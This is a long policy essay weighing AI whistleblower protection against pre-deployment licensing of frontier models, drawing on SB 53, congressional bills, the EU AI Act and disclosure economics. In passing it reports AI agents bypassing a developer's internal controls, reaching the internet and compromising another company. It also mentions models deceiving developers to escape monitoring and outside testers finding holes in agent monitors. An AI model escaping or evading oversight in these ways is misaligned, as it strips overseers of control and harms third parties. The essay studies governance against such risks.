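# Can insider disclosure substitute for pre-deployment licensing of frontier AI models?

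## What risk information is hidden, and four ways to bring it out

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and these companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Governments see only part of what the tests show. One proposed remedy is licensing, which would bar a company from releasing a frontier model, or in stricter versions from training one, until a public authority approves it. Another is insider disclosure, or whistleblowing, in which someone with inside access reports a danger internally, to an authority or to the public. Protecting whistleblowers looks cheaper than building a licensing agency, so it matters whether disclosure could replace licensing.

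Suppose a company plans to release a new model in six weeks. Its safety staff ask people without laboratory training to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen, half with the model's help and half with only a search engine. The group with the model does far better, and well enough to suggest that the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The sample is small, and some of the staff doubt that a good plan on paper would work in a real laboratory. A dozen employees have seen the results. The company can repeat the test, add filters, postpone the release or take no action, and nobody outside the company knows it faces this choice.

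### What developers know

The pathogen test result is hidden risk information, meaning evidence of danger that a company has and the authorities do not. Real developers get similar results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model past a danger threshold, and they tightened their safeguards as a precaution. The public knows about these cases because the companies announced them, and it does not know how many others there were, if any.

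Companies also know about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI said that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed internal warning signs weeks earlier.

Weaknesses in safeguards can also stay hidden. A company can find them before anyone else does, but only if it looks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which outsiders found such weaknesses. David Rein of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British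 and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their filters, which allowed the testers to find "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects.

Outsiders know least about internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how a company uses them. A legal power to demand information is of limited help, because an authority has to know whom to ask. Charnock and colleagues list what an authority would want to learn: how far internal models outperform the public ones, how long they run without human steering, and what share of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This matters because a compromised or misaligned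 model doing this work could plant flaws in code or poison the training data of its successors. In the invented case, staff may already be using the model every day of the six weeks.

### Why a company may keep quiet

Under US law, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a rule for its sector (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

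Competition is the most obvious motive for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of how a company divides its computing power can reveal a new training run to rivals well before release, and that news of a shift towards internal research could push those rivals to hurry. Some secrecy is also in the public interest, because a full description of a safeguard helps attackers get round it. Charnock and colleagues think that confidential reports to regulators and trusted third parties would deal with most of these worries. Companies would still worry that the regulator will dislike what it reads.

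Companies also have reasons to keep risk information from investors and courts. Public companies in the US must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, but a bad test result is not a cybersecurity incident, and a company about to raise money has little reason to volunteer the result. Written warnings in a company's files are also useful to anyone who later sues it. In litigation over Guidant's medical devices, for instance, company documents showed that Guidant had considered warning doctors of hazards.

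The public might still infer bad results from a company's silence. If firms with good results publish them, people can suspect those that publish nothing. A firm with middling results then does better to publish too, and the same reasoning applies to firms with worse results until everyone has disclosed. The economist Sanford Grossman described this "unraveling" in 1981. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the law-and-economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show that it stops short of full disclosure because outsiders cannot tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test.

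To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose product risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and three in four firms have tested their products. A firm that has tested then publishes any risk below about 67 and hides anything above it. Half of the silent firms have never tested, and their average risk is 50. The other half are hiding results that average 83. The public can't tell the two groups apart, so it treats every silent firm as a 67. A firm that knows its product's risk is 95 therefore seems 28 points safer than it is if it stays silent. This model also assumes that customers suffer the harm, which gives them good reason to be suspicious. Most victims of a catastrophe would never have been customers, so the market would penalize silence even less.

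### Finding out and passing on

An authority learns of a danger only if someone finds out about it (acquisition) and someone passes on the finding (revelation). The invented company has managed acquisition, because it ran the test. If it had skipped the test, the twelve employees would have had nothing to report, however brave and well protected they were.

A disclosure rule can bring out more of what firms know but lead fewer of them to test. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm weighs the cost of a test against what the result will be worth to it. If the firm may keep silent, it can publish a good result to raise sales and withhold a bad one, losing only the cost of the test. If it must publish everything, a bad result lowers sales, so testing is worth less to the firm and fewer firms test. Which regime is better for society depends on the size of these effects, since the public hears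 more good news when disclosure is voluntary and more of the known bad news when it is compulsory. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, more firmly favored compulsory disclosure by sellers, finding that the freedom to keep silent leads them to gather more information than is socially worthwhile.

The argument for silence applies poorly to frontier AI because it depends on the value of extra good news to shoppers, and extra good news about a model does little for the people a catastrophe would kill. The worry about testing applies more strongly to frontier AI, because a developer that has not looked for a danger cannot fix it either.

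Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should simply make them disclose the results. In practice, regulators know too little to control testing that well. US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. A licensing authority that prescribes tests for AI models would have the same difficulty with dangers it had not thought of.

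### Harm that nobody can undo

The value of a late warning depends on whether the harm can be repaired. After a network breach, the victim can close the hole, rebuild the servers and claim compensation, and other companies can learn from the incident. Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it or compensate for it once it has begun. The clearest example would be a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, warns that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", and adds that experts disagree about how likely these harms are.

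When a harm is reversible, a report after the first accident can prevent a second, but the risk of an irreversible harm has to be reported before the harm occurs. Suppose the invented company plans to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A warning in week five could stop the release. The same warning in week seven would be too late, because strangers would already have copies that no authority can recall. Even a warning before release could be too late if someone has already stolen the weights or the model has already done damage while staff were using it internally.

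Acting early is risky because early evidence is usually poor. Policymakers who respond too soon may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) puts this dilemma at the centre of its study of California's law. The pathogen test raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because its result might be a false alarm. But a company that delays a safe model by a month loses money and perhaps a lead over rivals, and it can recover from both losses.

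### The four instruments

Insider disclosure depends on one of the twelve employees going to a manager, an authority or a newspaper. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) observes that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law. Owning a model that did alarmingly well on a test may not be a crime, so protection written for AI would have to cover dangers as well as offences.

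Mandatory reporting requires the company itself to tell an authority about risks or incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Liability requires a company to pay for harm it has caused, and courts enforce it after the event. It brings out information because the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to look for dangers beforehand, and a lawsuit can force it to disclose its files afterwards.

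Licensing, also called approval regulation, instead bars the company from releasing the model until the authority agrees. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Congress, would require such approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law.

| | Insider disclosure | Mandatory reporting | Liability | Licensing |
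|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | An employee, contractor or former employee | The company | The injured party; the company, when a court orders it to | The company, as applicant, and any outside testers |
| To whom | A manager, an authority or the public | An authority, sometimes also the public | A court | The licensing authority |
| What triggers it | One person's decision to speak | A date or an event named in the law | Harm, followed by a lawsuit | The company's wish to release or train a model |
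| When it arrives | At any time; before release only if the insider is quick | Before release for some risk reports, afterwards for most incidents | After release and after the harm, though the threat works earlier | Before release |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The insider, who must persuade others of the danger | The authority, which must show that a report was missing or false | The injured party, who must show that the company caused the harm and, under many rules, was careless | The company, which must show that the risk is acceptable |
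| What happens after silence | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead; a fine may follow if the authority finds out | The release goes ahead; damages may follow if someone can trace the harm | No release |

The bottom row shows how licensing differs from the rest. If nobody mentions the pathogen test, the company releases the model on schedule unless the law requires a licence. Even if a licence is required, the company might submit a long file that omits the test, and a reviewer who does not know of the test may well approve the release.

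In late 2026, no US federal statute required a licence for frontier models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, under a voluntary accord. California and the European Union had reporting duties for developers and legal protections for insiders, in California's case chiefly through its 2025 law SB 53.

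### Substitutes and complements

In economics, two instruments are substitutes if having one lowers the value of adding the other, and complements if having one raises it. In everyday use, "substitute" means something stronger, that one thing can replace the other. Two instruments can easily be substitutes in the economic sense when neither can replace the other.

Suppose 100 dangerous models would reach the public if nobody intervened. Protected insiders alone would stop 40 of them, and a licence alone would stop 50. If the licence also stops half of the 60 that insiders miss, the two together stop 70. Adding the licence to insider disclosure therefore stops 30 more models, rather than the 50 it would stop alone, so the two instruments are substitutes. But 30 is still a large number of dangerous models to let through. Insiders could replace the licence only if the additional models it stopped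 were too few, or the harm from them too small, to justify its cost.

If companies have instead become good at hiding bad results from reviewers, a licence alone stops only 20 models. Insiders alone still stop 40, but they can also tell reviewers which test results to ask for, so the two together again stop 70. Adding the licence therefore stops 20 more models when insiders are unprotected and 30 more when they are protected, which makes the instruments complements.

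Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, expect the second pattern. They propose a central office for the AI industry that would receive and investigate tips and offer insiders money or protection. They call such programmes a potential "force multiplier" because tips uncover breaches of other rules. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they did not measure the effect. Their 30 cases, drawn from lists of well-known whistleblowers, concern what moves people to speak and what happens to them afterwards. The effect also depends on having other rules to enforce. An employee who reports the missing pathogen test gives an authority much more to act on if omitting that test from a licence application is already an offence.

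## The case for relying on insiders

In the invented company, a dozen people knew the result of the pathogen test before any authority could have asked for it. This early knowledge is the main reason to rely on insiders. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, write that employees "see AI's risks first". A licensing agency would have to hire experts to rediscover what employees already know.

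Protecting insiders also demands little of industry or the state. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, describes whistleblower laws as a light burden on industry, easy to enforce and plausibly useful against many kinds of risk. The state needs an office to receive reports and courts to hear claims of retaliation, but it does not have to examine models that nobody is worried about.

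Relying on insiders also means the state doesn't have to settle in advance what counts as safe. A licensing authority must choose its tests and its pass mark before it can refuse anyone a license, and experts disagree about both. An insider can report an alarming result that no official thought to ask about. However, whoever receives the report will still need a standard for deciding whether the danger justifies stopping the company.

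Insiders can also report on internal deployment. A licence tied to release does not cover a model that staff use for months before the company applies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) calls internal use a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals, and describes a federal review framework that would reportedly limit employees' access to a model during a 30-day review. Even that review would not cover the months before the company submits the model, when only its own staff can see how it is used.

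Finally, insiders may help even if they never speak, because a manager who expects a leak has less reason to hide a bad result. Suppose hiding the pathogen test saves the invented company $100 million, while exposure would cost it $300 million in lawsuits and lost business. Hiding the result pays as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. If each of the twelve employees has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 22%, so the manager keeps quiet. If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 46%, and hiding the result no longer pays.

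But the manager could show the result to three people instead of twelve, which brings the chance of exposure back down to 14%, or cancel the test, which brings it to zero. Employees' decisions to report are also not independent, since they share the same bosses and fears. There is little direct evidence of deterrence. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, point to research in which companies improved their internal reporting policies once regulators took whistleblower protection seriously. Better policies may well reduce concealment, but that is a further inference.

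### Instead of licences, or whatever else is done

Supporters of insider protection disagree about what other measures should accompany it. Some like it partly because it leaves the decision to release a model with the company. LawAI found that whistleblower laws were less controversial than expected among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. California's SB 53 won approval from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, the earlier safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. These supporters come closest to wanting insider disclosure instead of licensing, although someone can welcome SB 53 without thinking it sufficient.

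Abra Ganz and Karl Koch want insiders protected whatever else the state does. Ganz leads research on AI whistleblowing at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders. They welcome SB 53's protections but complain that the law puts the heaviest responsibility "on the wrong shoulders", because it leaves individual employees to report specific dangers at the risk of their careers. They would rather the state required companies to find and report those dangers, with whistleblowers as a backstop for when a company fails to do so.

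### "Trust but verify"

In the California report on frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that the state require companies to publish information about their systems, and then create independent ways to check it, including whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Both can reveal information beyond what developers choose to disclose. The report presents its principles as a package and endorses no particular bill.

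SB 53 put much of this into law. It requires the largest developers to write and publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to the state. Suppose the invented company's plan promises to delay any model that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen. Only someone who has seen the test result can tell that the company is about to break that promise.

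Ziosi and colleagues, who studied how to put California's law into practice, describe it as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their safety practices, and public bodies gain the power to verify their claims. Much depends on decisions California has yet to make, such as which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

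This reasoning does not rule out licensing. Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 should not be the final step in American AI governance, and they expect many governments to want assurance about safety testing before allowing a model to be deployed. A supporter of "trust but verify" could decide in a few years that the evidence justifies licensing. Someone who fears irreversible harm may reply that the evidence could come too late.

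### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. This protection works well for fraud or illegal dumping, where legislators have already identified the harm and banned it.

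LawAI shows where section 1102.5 fails with an example much like the pathogen test, in which the company decides to release the model anyway. If no rule forbids the release, an employee who warns the government has not reported a violation, so the section does not stop the company from firing that employee. This is especially likely with new dangers, which legislators have had no time to ban.

Trade-secret law is a second problem. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who gives officials frightening results from a lawful test may therefore risk a lawsuit as well as their job. Many employees have also signed nondisclosure agreements. A court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but few people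 want to risk being sued.

The remedy is to protect employees who believe an activity is dangerous, even if they can't point to a statute it violates. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a similar standard for government workers. If the law requires only a reasonable belief, employees remain protected when the danger later proves smaller than it looked.

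That matters in the invented company because the evidence there is uncertain. An employee who had to prove that the model could cause a pandemic would have no case by week five. It is much easier to show that the test gave good grounds for concern, and the "substantial and specific" requirement still excludes vague unease about AI.

Under a broad rule, some reports will be false alarms. LawAI also warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and a public account of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Both risks are reasons to send reports to officials in confidence, rather than to protect only reports of illegality.

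### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 closes part of this gap. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known developers above the computing threshold in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI above both the computing and revenue thresholds.

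Every employee of these companies can report a breach of SB 53 itself. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, for example, and requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety plans. An employee who reasonably believes the company has broken one of these rules has ordinary whistleblower protection, because breaking them is now illegal.

Only a smaller group can report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a stolen model that causes injury or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The wording might cover everyone who works on information security, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophes. LawAI thinks it probably covers most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

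The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
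- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The pathogen test could qualify under the first of these. Because the definition covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, staff could also report a danger from purely internal use. The definition excludes a cyberattack that a human directs with the model's help, however large the damage, and may also exclude a series of smaller incidents that together kill hundreds.

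The employee can report the danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee does not have to report it to the company first. The list of recipients does not include journalists or the general public.

The largest developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its response and inform its board of reports and responses every quarter. This makes a report harder for a manager to suppress than an email. However, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet the higher standard of "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but weak suspicion could lose their anonymity and have no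 claim under SB 53.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop. The law also shifts the burden of proof to the employer. The state's Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation.

### Criticism and defence of SB 53

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An earlier version of the bill would have protected contractors as well as employees. The enacted version leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models, unless a court treats some long-term contractors as employees. Ganz and Koch add that legislators removed protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute, so a nondisclosure agreement can still silence an evaluator whose warnings the company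 ignores. The amendments did broaden the bill in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people.

The $10,000 fine is a weak deterrent. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. LawAI contrasts the fine with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because damages can exceed the fine and an injunction can restrain the company. But the employee has to bring the case, and only after the retaliation has begun.

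LawAI also worries that the high threshold will discourage reports. An employee may be sure that a model is dangerous but unable to say whether it would injure 40 people or 60. In New York, by contrast, the danger of significant harm to even one person can be enough.

The best defence of the narrow eligibility rule is that people whose job is managing catastrophic risk will usually make better-informed reports. This defence would be more convincing if the rule also protected outside evaluators, who do much the same work. SB 53's supporters can also fairly say that the law makes many kinds of concealment illegal, which gives every employee something to report.

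The bigger weakness is that a report may not lead to any action. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. If an employee of the invented company tells the Attorney General about the pathogen test in week five, SB 53 may protect that employee's job, but it does not clearly give anyone the power to postpone the release.

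### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would give AI insiders their first federal protection. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

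Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) find in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill of the same name already meets most of what they consider best practice. Employees could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. Nobody could sign away these rights in a nondisclosure agreement, and a company could not force a dispute into private arbitration. To win a retaliation case, an employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the company's action against them. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay with interest.

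Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete a phrase from the bill that has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The bill protects a report about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee may have to prove both that the danger was real enough and that the company's response was inadequate. The invented company could add a weak filter and argue that it had responded.

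The bill would also leave some insiders without protection, as the invented company illustrates.

| Who reports the pathogen test, if the company has broken no law | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| A safety employee who ran the test, to a federal authority | Protected | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| An engineer from another team who saw the result, to a federal authority | Unclear | Same condition |
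| An independent contractor of the company, to a federal authority | Probably not protected | Same condition |
| An employee of an outside testing organisation, to a federal authority | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Any of these people, to a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

The bill also has financial gaps. Employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth in shares they can sell only when the company allows it, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the bill does not clearly forbid a company to claw those shares back. The bill contains no civil fine either. Gitau and colleagues propose one of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion.

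A further criticism is that although making a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable helps an employee in court, an employee who does not know it is unenforceable may still keep quiet. In finance, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule prohibits imposing such an agreement at all. The commission collected an $18 million penalty in one case under the rule, and Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the rule for AI.

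In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it must pass. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in August 2026. The House draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If that override reached SB 53, insiders in California would trade their state protections for federal ones, and could be worse off if the federal ones were weaker.

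### Europe

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The protection still covers only reports of illegal conduct, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores an alarming test may therefore be breaking the law, which its employees could report. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects family members. LawAI thinks this matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

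The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if no American office has comparable expertise. Koch's organisation surveyed employees at frontier companies, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. California's Attorney General has since announced plans to hire an AI expert. Employees in California would take a legal risk if they told the AI Office about a danger that broke no law, because SB 53's list of recipients for such reports includes no foreign authority.

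### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers to let companies police themselves. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure problems are fixed.

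The accord creates no legal duties. Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump also doubted outsiders could inspect such complex models. That doubt counts against licensing, but it is also a reason to protect people who already understand the models, and none of the four layers protects them.

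Signatories differed in their views of the accord. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start, and Amodei said ways to address the risks were still under discussion. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied. He credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). According to the text of the accord, Congress may one day turn the commitments into law.

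Outside experts were also divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also note that companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had promised them before.

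Self-policing had some success the day before the signing, when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, however, the New York Times reported from company emails that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The accord would give such warnings another route to the board, but it would add no protection for employees who went to the government after the board also ignored them.

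## The case for licensing before release

If an employee of the invented company reports the pathogen test in week five, no authority has a clear power to postpone the release. Under a licensing law, the company could not release the model until an authority approved it, whether or not anyone had reported a problem, and the company would have to justify the release.

### How a licence would work

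A licensing law first needs a rule for deciding which models require a licence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would base it on the amount of computing power used in training, with 10^26 operations as the usual threshold. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins, but they often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. A company planning to exceed the threshold would notify the authority. Belfield suggests that companies could eventually need approval for the training run itself, followed by a separate decision on release.

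The company then submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe. Nuclear regulators already require safety cases for power plants. The invented company would have to explain why the pathogen result should not stop the release. It might argue that its filters catch dangerous requests, or that a plan that looks good on paper rarely works in a laboratory.

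Outside testers check this argument by running their own tests. They might repeat the pathogen test with more people and try to get past the filters. To do this, they need access to the model and perhaps to its weights.

The authority can approve the model, refuse it or require more work first. In Belfield's scheme, a regulator still in doubt could demand further tests, stronger safeguards or additional training. Approval can also carry conditions. The invented company might have to keep the model on its own servers, restrict biological questions to vetted laboratories and report any successful attack on the filters. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which examines how approval would fare under US law, borrows conditions from nuclear licensing. It proposes requiring features that prevent accidents, such as isolating a system from outside networks and protecting its weights from theft.

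A company that disagrees with a licensing decision needs a way to appeal, normally to a court. Mark and Scher advise regulators to specify what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement begins, because this affects what procedure the government must follow before refusing a license.

The authority also needs the power to withdraw a licence. If somebody defeats the filters a month after release, the authority can suspend the licence and the company can switch the model off. This works only while the company controls every copy, so it would fail if the authority had allowed the weights to be published.

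### What silence costs the company

Suppose the release is worth V to the company, gathering convincing evidence costs c, and the authority accepts that evidence with probability p. If no licence is required, the company can release the model without submitting evidence and earn V. If a licence is required, the company earns nothing unless it applies, and applying earns pV − c on average. If V is $500 million, c is $20 million and p is 70%, applying is worth $330 million, so the company has a strong reason to gather evidence and submit it.

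Polinsky and Shavell found that disclosure rules can lead firms to test less. Licensing before release addresses this problem because a company can't sell an untested model.

Licensing gives companies a reason to withhold bad results, because they have to persuade the licensing authority to approve their models. A company that ran a pathogen test twice, for example, would want to submit only the better result. The authority can make this harder by requiring applicants to register each test before running it and to report every outcome, with penalties for omissions. Staff could still try a test informally first and register it only if the result looked promising.

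### Approval as persuasion

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) treats seeking approval as a costly effort to persuade. A firm pays for research bit by bit, and each result changes the estimated probability that its product is good. The firm wins approval when this estimate reaches a set standard, and gives up if it falls to a lower level where more research is no longer worth the money.

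Suppose everyone begins 70% sure that the invented company's model is safe, which is odds of 7 to 3. Each favourable test result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, so it triples the odds. The first raises q to 87.5%, and the second to just over 95%. If S is 95%, the company needs two favourable results in a row.

The right value of S depends on the stakes. If a safe model would bring society $10 billion and a dangerous one would cost it $1 trillion, approval makes sense only when the odds of safety are better than 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. At that threshold, the company now needs four good results in a row.

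A higher standard makes the company test more, unless it is so high that the company gives up. Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, society is better off leaving the release decision to the company. This exception probably does not apply to most safety tests, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. It might apply if the authority demanded proof that a model would never deceive its developers, because nobody yet knows how to prove that.

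### Blocking beforehand or undoing afterwards

An authority learns a lot about a product by letting people use it, which is an argument for releasing first and watching closely. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models when this is worth the risk. In the model, an activity changes social welfare by θ in a first period and by nθ in a second. Nobody knows θ, which may be negative, until the activity is under way. The regulator can then stop it at a cost k, and does so if the future loss is greater than k. Blocking the activity beforehand is right only if its expected effect is negative and k is above a certain threshold.

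Suppose a model has an 80% chance of adding $10 billion to welfare in its first year and a 20% chance of subtracting $90 billion, an average loss of $10 billion. The later years together count five times as much as the first. If the model turns out well, society gains $60 billion in all. If it turns out badly, the regulator stops it, and society loses $90 billion plus k, the cost of undoing the release. Trying the model out is worthwhile as long as k is below $150 billion. If nobody can undo the release, the average loss over both periods is $60 billion, and the regulator should refuse to allow it.

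For a given average θ, greater uncertainty raises the threshold because a trial can reveal more, so uncertainty alone is a poor argument for licensing. A better argument is that some releases cannot be undone. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, k is effectively infinite, and even a model on the company's own servers could cause a catastrophe in the first period. Ottaviani and Wickelgren add that firms may raise k on purpose, citing Facebook's integration of WhatsApp, which would make a breakup costlier. An AI company could similarly encourage hospitals and banks to depend on its model.

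The requirement that the expected effect be negative makes a broad ban harder to justify, since many frontier models probably do more good than harm. A licence is easier to justify under this requirement, because tests before release can identify the models that are expected to do harm.

Governments could instead rely on penalties after the event. *Incentives to Innovate and Social Harm* (Immordino, Pagano and Polo, 2011) compares penalties with authorisation when a firm's research may lead to something harmful. It finds that if a firm cannot pay a fine larger than its wealth, strict authorisation is best once harm is likely enough. The limit on fines clearly applies to frontier AI, since a company worth $500 billion that did $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. Whether harm is likely enough is harder to judge, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that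 a given model will cause a catastrophe.

### Why theory favours lenient approval

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares authorisation, compulsory withdrawal and liability in a model that combines research before release with learning after it. Without regulation, the firm in the model releases its product immediately and never withdraws it, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Even so, the paper concludes that an authority that licenses products should be lenient.

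Their reason is that the firm decides how much research to do. A good product often benefits other people more than the firm can charge for. If this extra benefit is large, the firm has too little reason to persist with its research, and a strict standard may lead it to abandon a product that society would want. The authority should then approve on weaker evidence than it would demand if it controlled the research, and courts should not add liability. If the extra benefit is small, the authority can keep to that stricter standard, and liability can discourage the firm from doing too much research.

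An authority can be lenient in this sense and still demand a lot. If the ideal standard for the hypothetical company's model is 99% confidence, a lenient authority might accept 98%.

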